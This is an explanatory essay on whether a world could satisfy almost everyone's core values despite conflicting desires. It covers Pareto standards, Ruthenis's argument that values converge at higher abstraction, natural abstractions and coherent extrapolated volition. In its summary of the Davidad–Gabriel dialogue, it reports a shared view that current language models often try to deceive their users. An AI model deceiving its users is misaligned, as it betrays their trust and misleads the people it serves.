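# Can a World Satisfy Almost Everyone's Core Values When Their Desires Conflict?

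## What it means to reconcile conflicting preferences

People want incompatible things, so a shared question in ethics, economics and political theory is whether the world could be arranged to suit nearly everyone, and how well it would have to suit them. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about artificial intelligence and human values, illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary cases in the essay *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* (GreaterWrong, 2023).

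In the first case, one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that just knowing it exists offends them. Another person loves seafood and hates pizza. Each person's perfect world would exclude the other's favorite food and make the other miserable. Ruthenis thinks the two could still live happily enough in a world where people eat what they like and never have to deal with the food they hate, though each would still dislike knowing that the other's dish exists and would have to put up with it.

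The second case is harder. A true sadist is someone whose central wish is that other people suffer, and no arrangement of dining rooms helps with a wish like that, because whatever makes the others happier makes the sadist less so. Ruthenis mentions sadists alongside people who want to kill everyone, and concludes that a world perfect for all is out of the question. (Whether the sadist's wish deserves any weight is a separate dispute.)

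### Preferences, worlds and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular person ranks X above Y. It is subjective because it belongs to that person and does not imply that X is better in itself. Because a preference is a comparison, "I like pizza" does not express one unless an alternative to pizza is specified.

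Everyday comparisons omit a lot of context. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat may mean that they would rather have only a dog than only a cat or, if they already have a cat, that they would rather have both than just the cat. Philosophers often avoid this problem by comparing whole worlds. A world is a complete way things could go, including how everyone in it lives. A specific desire is a want for a particular thing or state of affairs, such as eating pizza or there being no seafood. People have many specific desires, and these conflict, so a person who ranks two worlds has to weigh all of them together.

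A core value is something a person cares about so deeply that they would find a world without it unacceptable, whatever else that world offered. Ruthenis's optimistic conclusion about the two eaters holds only if hatred of the other's food is not a core value for either of them. That is very likely true of squid. But Ruthenis also invites readers to substitute more contentious examples from politics, and the assumption is much less safe for something like blasphemy, because a believer may find it intolerable that anyone blasphemes anywhere.

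A utility function is a rule that gives each world a number, higher when the person prefers it more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, a person's preferences allow such a rule if the person can compare any two options, the comparisons are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and they meet a technical condition called continuity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A would need a higher number than itself. To prevent confusion, Arbital's online reference article *Utility function* explains that the function describes what someone prefers, not what they ought to prefer, and that it differs from utilitarianism, which is a moral theory.

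Suppose the two eaters currently have the shared canteen, and each would call a world good enough if it scored 6 or more.

| World | Pizza lover | Seafood lover |
|---|---|---|
| No seafood anywhere | 10 | 0 |
| No pizza anywhere | 0 | 10 |
| Shared canteen: both dishes, one room, no escape from the smell | 4 | 4 |
| Separate kitchens: each eats what they like and never meets the other's food | 8 | 8 |

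On the weakest reading, numbers like these show only the order of someone's preferences. The pizza lover's 10, 8, 4 and 0 could just as well be 100, 7, 6 and 1, with the "good enough" line moved to match, so it would be meaningless to say that separate kitchens are *nearly* as good as a world without seafood. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave the gaps between the numbers a meaning by asking about gambles. On their reading, the 8 means that the pizza lover is indifferent between having separate kitchens for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the seafood-free world and a 20 per cent chance of the pizza-free one.

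Even then, the two columns do not share a unit. Doubling every number in the seafood lover's column, or adding 50 to each, would not change the preferences it represents. We therefore cannot infer that the seafood lover's 8 is as much happiness as the pizza lover's 8. The standards that follow do not require this comparison, because each person only compares worlds within their own column.

### Three standards that are easy to confuse

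The most demanding standard requires a world that is everyone's ideal, the one each person ranks above all others. The pizza lover's ideal is the first row, and the seafood lover's is the second. No row has a 10 in both columns, so no world in the table meets this standard. The standard will also fail for almost any two people whose tastes differ about anything outside their own homes.

A second standard requires a world that almost everyone finds acceptable, meaning that they would endorse it as good enough even though it is not their ideal. Separate kitchens meet this standard because they score 8 for each side and the threshold is 6. This standard also requires less ability to compare options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say, and may never be able to say, whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda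 go extinct. A person with gaps like that in their ranking can still tell which worlds they would find acceptable.

The third standard is that a world must be better than the baseline for almost everyone. The baseline is the situation people compare a proposed world with when they judge whether it makes them better off. If the canteen is the baseline, a move to separate kitchens takes both eaters from 4 to 8. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, because it leaves at least one person better off than the baseline and nobody worse off. *Pareto principle* (Miller, 1998) illustrates the idea with a group that has shared out a basket of fruit. If some members can swap apples for cherries so that they enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less, they should swap, and keep swapping until no such exchange is left.

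Writers switch between the second standard and the third, sometimes within a page. Ruthenis wants a world that ranks very high by most people's preferences, which is the second, but also says that worlds strictly better by most people's preferences seem possible, which is closer to the third. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about what technological abundance could make possible, describes futures that more or less everyone would prefer. Drexler's 2024 essay of the same title is more exact, describing futures in which almost everyone is better off, and almost no one worse off, than in the current state. The word "almost" makes this looser than a Pareto improvement, which allows no losers.

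The difference matters because a change can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose both eaters have the same tastes as in the original example. If the canteen opens a second serving counter and both go from 4 to 5, that is a Pareto improvement, but neither finds the result acceptable. Now suppose they start in the world without seafood. Separate kitchens would take the seafood lover from 0 to 8 and the pizza lover from 10 to 8. Both would find the new world acceptable, but the move isn't a Pareto improvement because it leaves the pizza lover worse off.

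Whether people count as better off therefore depends largely on the starting point used for comparison. Drexler starts from the present. Philosophers who derive morality or justice from an imagined contract have used other starting points, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism lists the "state of nature" of the early modern writers, John Rawls's "original position" and David Gauthier's "initial bargaining position". Nearly any functioning society is a gain for nearly everyone in it compared with a lawless state of nature, but a change measured against the present has to leave today's winners at least as well off as they are now, which is a much harder condition to meet.

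Pareto *efficiency* is a poor guide to whether people can live with a world. A world is efficient when no Pareto improvement is available. The seafood-free world is efficient even though the seafood lover is at 0, because any change that would help the seafood lover would make the pizza lover worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which people care only about how much food they get. A distribution in which millions starve is then efficient if no food goes to waste, and one in which nobody starves is inefficient if some does.

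If the sadist has a single victim, and the sadist's number always equals 10 minus the victim's, then no change can help one without hurting the other, so no Pareto improvement is possible from any baseline. Nor can both reach 6. If both lines dropped to 5, the only worlds that passed would be ones where the victim suffers a moderate amount, and it is hard to imagine anyone proposing that as a reconciliation. If such sadists exist, the second and third standards can be met only because they require satisfying almost everyone, rather than everyone.

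### Four kinds of conflict

Formally, two people's preferences conflict if they rank at least one pair of options in opposite orders. By that test, nearly everyone conflicts with everyone else. The eaters conflict over the first two rows of the table, although they agree that separate kitchens are better than the canteen. Asking what a conflict is about is more useful than asking whether one exists.

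Many conflicts are differences of taste about people's own lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, uses the colour of a person's walls as an example. If one householder wants pink walls and another wants white, their preferences conflict only if a single rule has to cover both houses. Both get what they want if each can choose the colour of their own walls.

But Sen also imagines a majority that would like the pink-walled householder's walls to be white, or that is "nosey enough" to feel that a person must sleep on their back. These are meddling preferences, which people hold about how others live even when it does not affect their own lives. Freedom of choice cannot fully satisfy a meddler, because the meddler objects to the other person's choice. The pizza lover's offence at distant seafood is a meddling preference, and it accounts for the two-point difference between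 the 8 for separate kitchens and the 10 for a world with no seafood.

A hostile preference is one that another person's suffering or frustration satisfies, so a sadist gets nothing from a change that leaves the victim content. A hostile preference can resemble an extreme form of meddling, but a meddling preference can be satisfied without making the other person unhappy. The pizza lover, for example, would be delighted if the seafood lover lost the taste for seafood and stayed just as happy.

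The remaining kind of conflict arises when people have rival claims on something they cannot share. It requires no ill will and no interest in how anyone else lives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how far people's values might converge in the long run, describes a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. If a second collector has the same wish, their shared value puts them in conflict, because they cannot both own every coin.

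Real conflicts usually involve several kinds of conflicting preferences. When two religious communities dispute a holy site, both may claim the land, each may object to how the other prays there, and a few people on either side may simply want the other side to lose. A remedy for one of these conflicts can leave the others unresolved.

### What "almost everyone" leaves open

Economists have long complained that the strict version of the third standard hardly ever gives an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that most public policies hurt some group to benefit others, so a principle that requires everyone to gain gives little guidance on most of them. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers. The standard reply is that if the winners do pay,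 the plain Pareto principle already approves the change, and if they don't, the losers are still worse off. Anyone who writes "almost everyone" has accepted that some people will lose, and should account for them.

In a population of eight billion, a world that 99 per cent of people find acceptable leaves out 80 million, and it matters who they are. They might be scattered individuals with very unusual tastes or an entire nation or faith, and the percentage would be the same. Forethought points out that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it does not especially value but a minority values highly, and such a loss has little in common with the sadist's. People may be happy to leave out sadists because of what sadists want, but that doesn't mean they would leave out a small religion because it is small.

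Counting the people above a line also ignores how far below it everyone else falls. If the line is at 6, a world where the remaining one per cent are at 5 counts the same as a world where they are at 0, though they are mildly disappointed in the first and have the worst life on their scale in the second. Several principles in political philosophy would distinguish the two worlds. Derek Parfit's view gives more weight to people the worse off they are, Harry Frankfurt's gives priority to those below some threshold of having enough, and the maximin rule gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. All three need a way to compare one person's situation with another's, which the columns in the table do not supply. Ruthenis's "most" and Drexler's "almost" do not by themselves commit either writer to any of these principles.

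Ruthenis argues that people who clash over pizza and seafood agree at a more general level, since they all want tasty food, and that human values at large may work the same way. Others expect people to agree only after reflection, when they know more and have thought for longer about what they want. A more radical proposal is to give each person their own world instead of a shared one. Drexler looks to abundance and trade, reasoning that people with a thousand times today's resources would have far less reason to fight over them. The view opposed to all of these is that core values themselves conflict, and that people agree so widely about health and wealth today largely because both are useful for almost any purpose.

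## The argument that people agree at a higher level of description

In *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, Ruthenis reaches this conclusion by describing the world in less detail. If we record only whether people enjoy their food, and not which dish is on the table, the conflict between the two eaters disappears. At a broad enough level of description, most people might favour the same thing, and Ruthenis's candidates are eudaimonia (living well), human flourishing and human empowerment.

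### Translating one person's values

The argument begins with a single person, whose values include both wants and rules such as "killing is bad". Ruthenis first converts them all into utility functions. For example, the rule against killing becomes a prediction that someone who accepts it will almost never kill, and that low probability then becomes a low utility for killing.

A commenter on the essay objected to the formula for this step because doubling all of someone's utilities changes the probabilities it produces but not the person's preferences. Ruthenis conceded that the essay had been wrong to treat utilities and probabilities as equivalent, but kept a narrower mathematical claim about how they are related. The conversion also turns prohibitions into finite numbers, which enough of something else can outweigh. Someone who considers a prohibition absolute would not recognise the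 result as their own view.

The next step is to describe the world in fewer, broader variables. A very detailed description would track every atom. "I'm happy" is much broader, because it could be true under countless arrangements of a person's atoms. Descriptions can get broader still, moving from people to social groups, countries and civilisation as a whole.

To carry a utility function up to a broader level, we have to know what the broad state implies about the details. It rarely settles them. Ruthenis gives the example of asking how happy your grandmother is likely to be, given the state of the world economy. The answer is a set of probabilities, and the value of a broad state is roughly the average value of the detailed states it might turn out to be, weighted by how likely each one is:

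value of a broad state = sum of (probability of each detailed state, given the broad state × utility of that detailed state)

As the descriptions get broader, separate values merge. "I like pizza and seafood" becomes "I like tasty food", and "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people". Ruthenis thinks someone who kept broadening the descriptions might end up caring about only one variable.

We could then repeat the exercise for everyone and compare the results. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all the top-level utility functions are identical, so nobody has to decide how to combine them. (If they differ, Ruthenis would multiply them together.) A function like this would give the same value to an enormous number of worlds. People could change, form new relationships and reorganise their societies without lowering that value, as long as nothing nightmarish happened. Ruthenis compares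 the function to a safety net. The goal is therefore a world that almost everyone finds acceptable, though it would not be each person's ideal.

Ruthenis also wonders whether humanity has been pursuing a shared aim all along. If pizza lovers govern for a century and seafood lovers for the next, their particular policies cancel out, but both leave the world with more tasty food. Ruthenis doesn't strongly believe this and accepts that history may be too noisy for the idea to be useful.

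Even a clear record of progress would be ambiguous, because people with different ultimate aims would all try to increase health and wealth. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, and people who value satisfied preferences. Both agree that health is good for a person, though neither side thinks it is good in itself. Forethought expects the two sides to diverge once everyone has about as much health and wealth as they can use, and technology lets each side pursue exactly what it values. The same doubt applies to empowerment, since power is useful to nearly everyone, whatever they plan to do with it.

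### What the counting argument proves

Ruthenis offers a counting argument for expecting values to merge, but says it only slightly supports the hypothesis. There are fewer countries than people, fewer stars than atoms, and fewer moods than ways to arrange the atoms in a brain. If there are fewer broad states than detailed ones, some people whose detailed preferences conflict must have the same broad preference.

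Six detailed states can be ranked in 720 orders, even without ties. If we sort the six into two broad states, a person can only prefer one, prefer the other or be indifferent. Everyone with one of the 720 rankings must take one of those three positions, so many people who disagreed about the details will now agree.

But we can't tell from the counting which position people end up in. If everyone's preferences were random, two people would have a one in 720 chance of ranking all six detailed states identically, and a one in two chance of preferring the same broad state. The second chance is higher because the broader description leaves them fewer questions to disagree about. They already had a one in two chance of agreeing about any particular pair of detailed states. In a large population with random preferences, about half would favour each broad state.

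So if almost everyone favours flourishing, the explanation must be something people have in common, such as their biology or their need to live together, and counting cannot provide that explanation. Counting also cannot resolve the conflict between the sadist and the victim, because they are just as opposed when we sort worlds by whether the victim is suffering.

Whether people agree also depends on how we sort the worlds. The pizza lover gave 10 to a world without seafood, 0 to a world without pizza, 4 to the shared canteen and 8 to separate kitchens. The seafood lover gave the same four worlds 0, 10, 4 and 8. Suppose we sort them by whether both dishes are available and treat the worlds within each group as equally likely. Both eaters then give an average of 6 to the worlds with both dishes and 5 to the worlds with only one, so they agree.

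Suppose we sort the same worlds by whether seafood exists. The pizza lover gives 10 to the world without it and an average of 4 to the others, while the seafood lover gives them 0 and a little over 7, respectively. They strongly disagree again. Both descriptions sort the four worlds into two groups, so breadth alone doesn't explain why the two people agree under one of them.

### A model with six states

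Ruthenis defended the argument in the comments with a toy model. The world can be in one of six detailed states. States a, b and c all count as the broad state X, and d, e and f all count as Y. One person, here called Ada, ranks a above b and b above c. Another, Ben, ranks them the other way round. Both consider even their least favourite of the three far better than d, e or f. Ruthenis gave only these rankings, so the numbers below are for illustration.

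| State | Ada | Ben | Ada, if c violates a core value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (counts as X) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| b (counts as X) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| c (counts as X) | 4 | 10 | -50 |
| d, e or f (count as Y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average for X, with a, b and c equally likely** | 7 | 7 | -11 |

In the first two columns, X is worth 7 to both and Y is worth nothing, so both prefer X. State b is an obvious compromise, but Ruthenis argues that they don't need to identify it. They could agree to pick a, b or c at random, and both would expect to do much better than in Y.

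The commenter who had prompted the model was unconvinced, because Ada and Ben still have to go back to the detailed states to settle on b, and they could choose to fight over a and c instead. Ruthenis's claim that both would be happy enough with any state in X has a related problem. If a world has to score at least 6 to be acceptable, as it did for the two eaters, then b is the only state that both accept, since Ben gets 4 in state a and Ada gets 4 in state c. They agree that X is better than Y, but that is much weaker than agreeing to accept any state in X.

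Ruthenis also says elsewhere in the essay that simplifying someone's values should never change what they would choose to do, given enough time to think. The model fails this test because Ada would choose a over c every time, while a utility function that distinguishes only X from Y assigns a and c the same utility.

In the last column, only Ada's score for c changes. It is now -50, perhaps because c is a flourishing society that permits what she considers blasphemy. Her average for X falls to -11, which is below the 0 she gives to Y, while Ben's average is still 7. They no longer agree at the higher level, because it leaves out a detail that matters enormously to Ada.

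Ada's average depends on how likely c is. If c has probability p, and a and b share the rest equally, X is worth 8.5 − 58.5p to her, which is positive when p is below about 14.5 per cent. If she learned that c was much less likely than she had feared, she would agree with Ben about X again without changing her values. A constitution that reliably prevented c would have the same effect. Ruthenis's solution for the two eaters works this way, since it guarantees that nobody will ever be forced to deal with the food they hate.

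The same dependence on probabilities can create agreement that won't last. Suppose Ada is 90 per cent sure that X will turn out to be a, and thinks b and c equally likely otherwise. X is then worth 6.85 to her, even though she values c at -50. Ben may be just as sure that X will turn out to be c. They would both campaign for X, and at least one would be badly wrong about what they would get. People who all say they want flourishing may be in this position.

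### Agreeing about the word "good"

The commenter's main objection was more general. Suppose we describe the world with only two states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, leaving things alone or swapping one state for the other. Practically everyone would adopt the same policy of swapping a bad world for a good one. But if two people disagree completely about which detailed worlds are good, each will try to undo the other's changes. A broad description has fewer states, but there are still many ways to decide which detailed worlds count as which state, and people can disagree about that.

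The commenter then applied the six-state model to an absurd case in which Ben is a flatworm. State a is the commenter's ideal world, b is the current world, c is the flatworm's ideal world, and d, e and f are worlds designed to be bad for both. The rankings fit the model exactly. But the commenter would not be happy enough in the flatworm's ideal world, and would not accept a flatworm's preference for the current world as a reason to stop trying to improve it.

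Ruthenis replied that the commenter would still be quite happy compared with the deliberately bad worlds. That is true, but almost any world is good compared with one designed to be terrible, so the comparison sets a very low bar. Ruthenis also said that the commenter sees no need to compromise because they don't care about the flatworm or think it has much bargaining power. This seems right too, but it means that agreement depends on how much people care about one another and how much power each has, and the six-state model leaves out both.

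Ruthenis's remaining reply was that the model omits better options, such as leaving the cubic mile around the flatworm as it is and giving the commenter the rest of the universe. This would satisfy both, but only because they would no longer have to share a world. It does not show that they agree about what a shared world should be like.

### Whether abstractions are in the world

Ruthenis had a more ambitious answer to the objection about "good" and "bad". On this view, a system's own behaviour determines which broad descriptions fit it, whatever the observer values. People's values may affect which systems they study, and plenty of people will never want a model of the publishing industry. But someone could start with a list of individual particles and the forces between them, without knowing what the particles made up, and discover that the whole system behaves like two astronomical bodies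 in orbit.

This answer rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. In Wentworth's account, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. To predict how a distant star will pull on a planet, for example, we need the star's mass and position but can ignore nearly everything about its individual atoms. Wentworth observes that these summaries are often short, and that science could hardly work as it does if they weren't. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

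If that is right, "good" and "bad" were poor examples, because they are not objective states of a system. Ruthenis would replace them with State A and State B, neutral labels for states that any careful observer could tell apart. The claim about human values is then that everyone would prefer the same state.

The commenter accepted that both eaters could recognise the idea of food that someone finds tasty. But this shared idea no longer summarises what either of them values, and it can't guide anyone's actions as their own values can. The pizza lover wants food that the pizza lover finds tasty, and the seafood lover wants food that the seafood lover finds tasty. These are different aims that happen to share a description. "Everyone has food that they find tasty" would be a shared aim, but to have it, each must care whether the other eats well, and their own appetites don't guarantee that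 they do.

A bigger problem for Ruthenis's argument is that even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely correct, the claim that nearly everyone prefers State A needs separate evidence. The hypothesis is about which concepts people form, and people can share a concept, as a sadist and a victim share the concept of suffering, while disagreeing about whether the thing it describes is desirable.

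*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis. It argues that for any concept, we could design an observer who senses the same world differently and never forms that concept. For example, an observer who cannot detect colour will have no concept of blue. This objection matters a good deal for comparisons between people and very different minds, but less here, since most people have similar senses.

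A different criticism applies more directly to human values. Steiner (2022), in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, considers a plan to give an AI system the right goal by finding the system's concept of human values. Steiner worries that people have many concepts called "human values", which they use in different contexts and in different ways of talking about people. If one of these concepts is natural, most of the others probably are too, and there may be a continuous range of them. The structure of the world would then narrow down the possible concepts, but not to one.

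*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively replies that some concepts are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if a greater number of efficient learners pick it up and if it is easier to locate in their picture of the world. The most natural concept of human values would then be a minimal one that captures what all the other concepts of human values have in common.

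One reader asked what use such a minimal concept would be. The author answered that it would be a safe goal to give a powerful AI system. That may be true, but safety from disaster is a modest aim. A common core leaves out whatever people disagree about, so it could rule out worlds that everyone considers terrible and still not help two communities that both claim the same holy site.

### A dispute about whether "good" is a natural abstraction

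Ruthenis dropped "good" from the argument because it isn't an objective state of a system. Others think "good" might be a natural abstraction. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written conversation between two people concerned with the risks of AI, Davidad defends this view and Gabriel rejects it.

Davidad believes that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, large language models came to understand what it means to be good, and that they no longer just mirror human values. Davidad thinks that becoming very capable involves learning almost all human concepts, including goodness, and correcting them until they fit together better. Gabriel thinks that neither people nor language models have found such a concept of goodness, and that people reason about morality fairly well in situations close to their ordinary experience but fail badly outside them.

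Gabriel suggested that anyone who had discovered what goodness is should be able to settle some hard questions, including abortion and eugenics. On abortion, Davidad answered that a fetus gradually acquires moral importance, so abortion carries almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Gabriel immediately disagreed, saying that early abortion has moral weight for many people and that most babies could not survive without their parents either.

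On eugenics, Davidad wanted to distinguish sharply between shrinking the gene pool and expanding it, and between forcing people and giving them options. Gabriel thought coercion mattered more, and that whether a gene pool counts as growing depends almost entirely on how you measure it. The two are friendly and both want to do good, but they still disagree about which actions and policies are good, as the commenter on Ruthenis's essay would expect.

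Davidad's best reply is an analogy with integrals. The concept of an integral is simple, but calculating one can take many seemingly unrelated tricks, and aliens would probably discover most of the same ones. People worked out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone properly defined an integral. Morality might now be at a similar stage, with the rule of law and the rights to life and property among its early results.

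Gabriel answered that if morality were like calculating integrals, we would by now have standard solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Gabriel takes the many qualifications on rights to life and property as a sign of how little we understand. Evidence for Davidad's side would include societies reliably solving their coordination problems, or settling a few lasting moral disputes with answers that become common knowledge. It would also include a way of breaking morality into parts that makes sense to most people whom both of them regard as moral experts. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032, so the disagreement can at least be tested.

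The evidence so far is thin. Davidad regained confidence mainly through long conversations with language models, and acknowledges that this should make some people suspicious. Existing benchmarks do not measure the quality in question well, and Davidad thinks someone with more than a thousand hours of experience needs about two hours to judge a new model. Gabriel worries that anyone who spends so much time with a system starts to share its associations and tastes, and so becomes a worse judge of it. They agree that current models often try to deceive their users, which Davidad blames on how companies train and instruct the models.

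A reader of the conversation raised a further doubt, pointing out that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, sometimes gave Russia's position on the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian. If a model's moral and political judgments change with the language of the question, it may have learned what several cultures consider good without finding anything that unites them. The same reader noted that the Aztecs believed human sacrifice sustained the gods, so their idea of a good society may have differed from ours because of a factual mistake, different values, or both. If the cause was a factual mistake, then in the six-state model they may have been wrong about which details would follow from which broad state.

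Even if Davidad is right, Ruthenis's hypothesis would not follow, because Davidad also believes that the vast majority of people have not yet understood what goodness is, and that even the best people only come close to it. If most people haven't grasped the concept, we can't assume that their present values already point towards it. They might accept it after learning more, but that is a different argument.

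### Preferences about how to simplify

Ruthenis also names a major problem with the argument. People have preferences about how to simplify their own values, and these preferences don't always fit the procedure of translating and averaging.

Someone may refuse to let money affect a decision about whose life to save. A calculation that converts lives and money into the same unit then violates one of the values it was supposed to represent. Another person may love pizza but think it would be wrong to let such a petty preference influence the future of humanity. They would want the preference left out, but the procedure would give it a small weight.

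Ruthenis's third example is someone who wants to be a good person but would also get a thrill from stealing. Ruthenis thinks most people in this position would rather be rid of the desire than satisfy it through thefts that do no harm.

Ruthenis maintains that people mostly simplify their values in roughly the way the model describes, and that the central idea still holds. But the exceptions are often crucial, and they leave Ruthenis worried that the only way to work out someone's top-level values may be to simulate that person's entire mind. Even a perfect simulation might not give a single answer, because the same person could arrive at very different values depending on what they experienced and in what order. Ruthenis would regard each result as equally legitimate. Whether Ada and Ben agreed about their top-level values could then depend on which arguments each of them heard first.

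## The argument that people would agree after reflection

People often want things because they have a fact wrong, have never heard a good argument against their view, or have misread their own motives. If they corrected all of that, some of their disagreements would disappear. Ruthenis left people's values as they are and described the world in less detail. This argument keeps the detail and is based on what people would want if they had learned and thought much more.

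The best-known version comes from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered what goal the makers of an extremely powerful AI system should give it if they could choose any. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agree.

### What one person would want

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses an example to show how ordinary it is to infer such a preference. A friend asks you to bring them orange juice from the refrigerator. There isn't any, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had known there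 was no orange juice.

The lemonade example involves only extra knowledge. Arbital's example of extra arguments is someone who wants revenge on a rival family, but who might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Its example of self-knowledge is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes their motives are good. A printout of the campaigner's emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change the campaigner's mind.

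In a harder case from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated preferences do not include killing Steve.

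This conclusion depends on Fred disliking his hatred. If he were proud of it, and would still be proud after any amount of argument and self-examination, the same procedure would leave it in place. Yudkowsky thinks most people have some wish to be better, but admits that this is only an intuition and calls it worthless as reasoning.

Extrapolated preferences also vary in their distance from the person they belong to. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people dealing with each other should stay at short distances, because they predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks others should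 accept Fred's answer.

### Acting only where people agree

Now suppose two people ask for juice and you can only bring one kind. Arbital suggests looking for a non-poisonous kind they both like. If there isn't one, you could flip a coin to decide who gets a juice they like, and choose one the other person feels indifferent about.

The proposal for humanity is similar. Suppose nearly everyone, after reflection, would want to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. A system that follows the proposal should prevent the disaster and not interfere with the toppings. It would protect both the pizza lover and the seafood lover from poisoning without deciding what they eat, and it would not try to create anyone's ideal world.

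Yudkowsky's proposal takes into account how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people share it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

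Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, because once a system requires compromise, it is almost impossible to remove that requirement through compromise. He means the whole proposal only as a starting point that humanity could use to choose a different arrangement.

Not interfering works when people disagree about pizza toppings, because they can eat different pizzas. But when two communities claim the same holy site, not interfering lets whoever controls it now keep it. And when a believer finds blasphemy intolerable anywhere, leaving blasphemers alone denies that believer what they want. One reader of Arbital's article argued more generally that many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives, and that these almost always compete because satisfying any of them uses resources.

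Arbital's answer to the worry that people may not agree is to ignore the matters on which they don't. It adds that if a procedure for working out what people want finds no agreement at all, its designer has probably chosen a silly method. That is reasonable in the paperclip case, because a procedure which finds that people don't mind being killed has surely gone wrong. But if we reject every procedure that finds no agreement, the results of the ones we keep can't be evidence that people agree.

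### Accepting the method before seeing the answer

People who disagree might still accept the same way of settling it. In an example from Arbital, two imaginary physicists disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan believes that it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, which is right, and Nannikan believes that it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI system that assumes the other's figure, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would seem wrong to both. But they could agree to build a system that follows the rules of probability, favours simpler explanations and draws its own conclusion.

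Yudkowsky applies this argument to a much more hostile pair. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent system and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew to do in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would ignore the advice. They would do better to tell him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. The programmers should then follow the same advice. Yudkowsky thinks they might, partly because they expect everyone to come to Islam after enough reflection.

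That expectation is a problem because it could lead Ada and Ben both to campaign for the broad state X, each sure that it would turn out to be their own favourite. The physicists and the terrorists are in much the same position. Arbital accepts that people can agree on a method more easily before it has produced an answer. In its example, a group of ancient Greeks build such a system, look at the result before putting it into effect, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle.

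The comparison with physics is also weak because an electron has a particular mass whatever physicists believe, while two people's extrapolated preferences may differ. Arbital says some difference is likely, and gives a second reason to accept the method. Before anyone knows the results, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the system should follow her extrapolated preferences and ignore Bob's, so including everyone is the obvious compromise. This is a decent argument for treating people fairly, but they could all accept the argument and still hate the outcome.

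People might not accept giving every living person equal weight, either. The reader who raised the point about resources listed other ways to count people. Someone rich might want to weight people by their current influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations. Equal weight would also take influence away from nearly all the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

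### Whether the idealised self is still you

Philosophers were already arguing about a similar idea, the "full information" account of a person's good. On this account, what is good for you is what you would want if you were fully informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that the account is attractive because it makes your good depend on something in you, which makes it less puzzling why you should care about your good.

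Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limitations the account removes play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things. For example, if someone who loves detective novels knew everything, they would already know who did it and might get nothing out of the books. It doesn't follow that the actual reader should give them up.

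We could instead treat the informed self as an adviser and ask what it would want for the actual person. Sobel objects to this too, according to a reader of Arbital's article. The adviser might find the person's life so hopeless compared with its own that it would recommend death. The reader proposes giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time, so that the person would seem merely misinformed. That might stop the adviser from recommending death, but a person can still change a great deal just by learning.

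Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers someone choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever they choose, they will come to value some of what that life contains. To decide, they would have to compare the desires of the different people they might become. Even an idealised self who had experienced both lives might not settle the comparison, because its verdict could depend on which life it experienced first.

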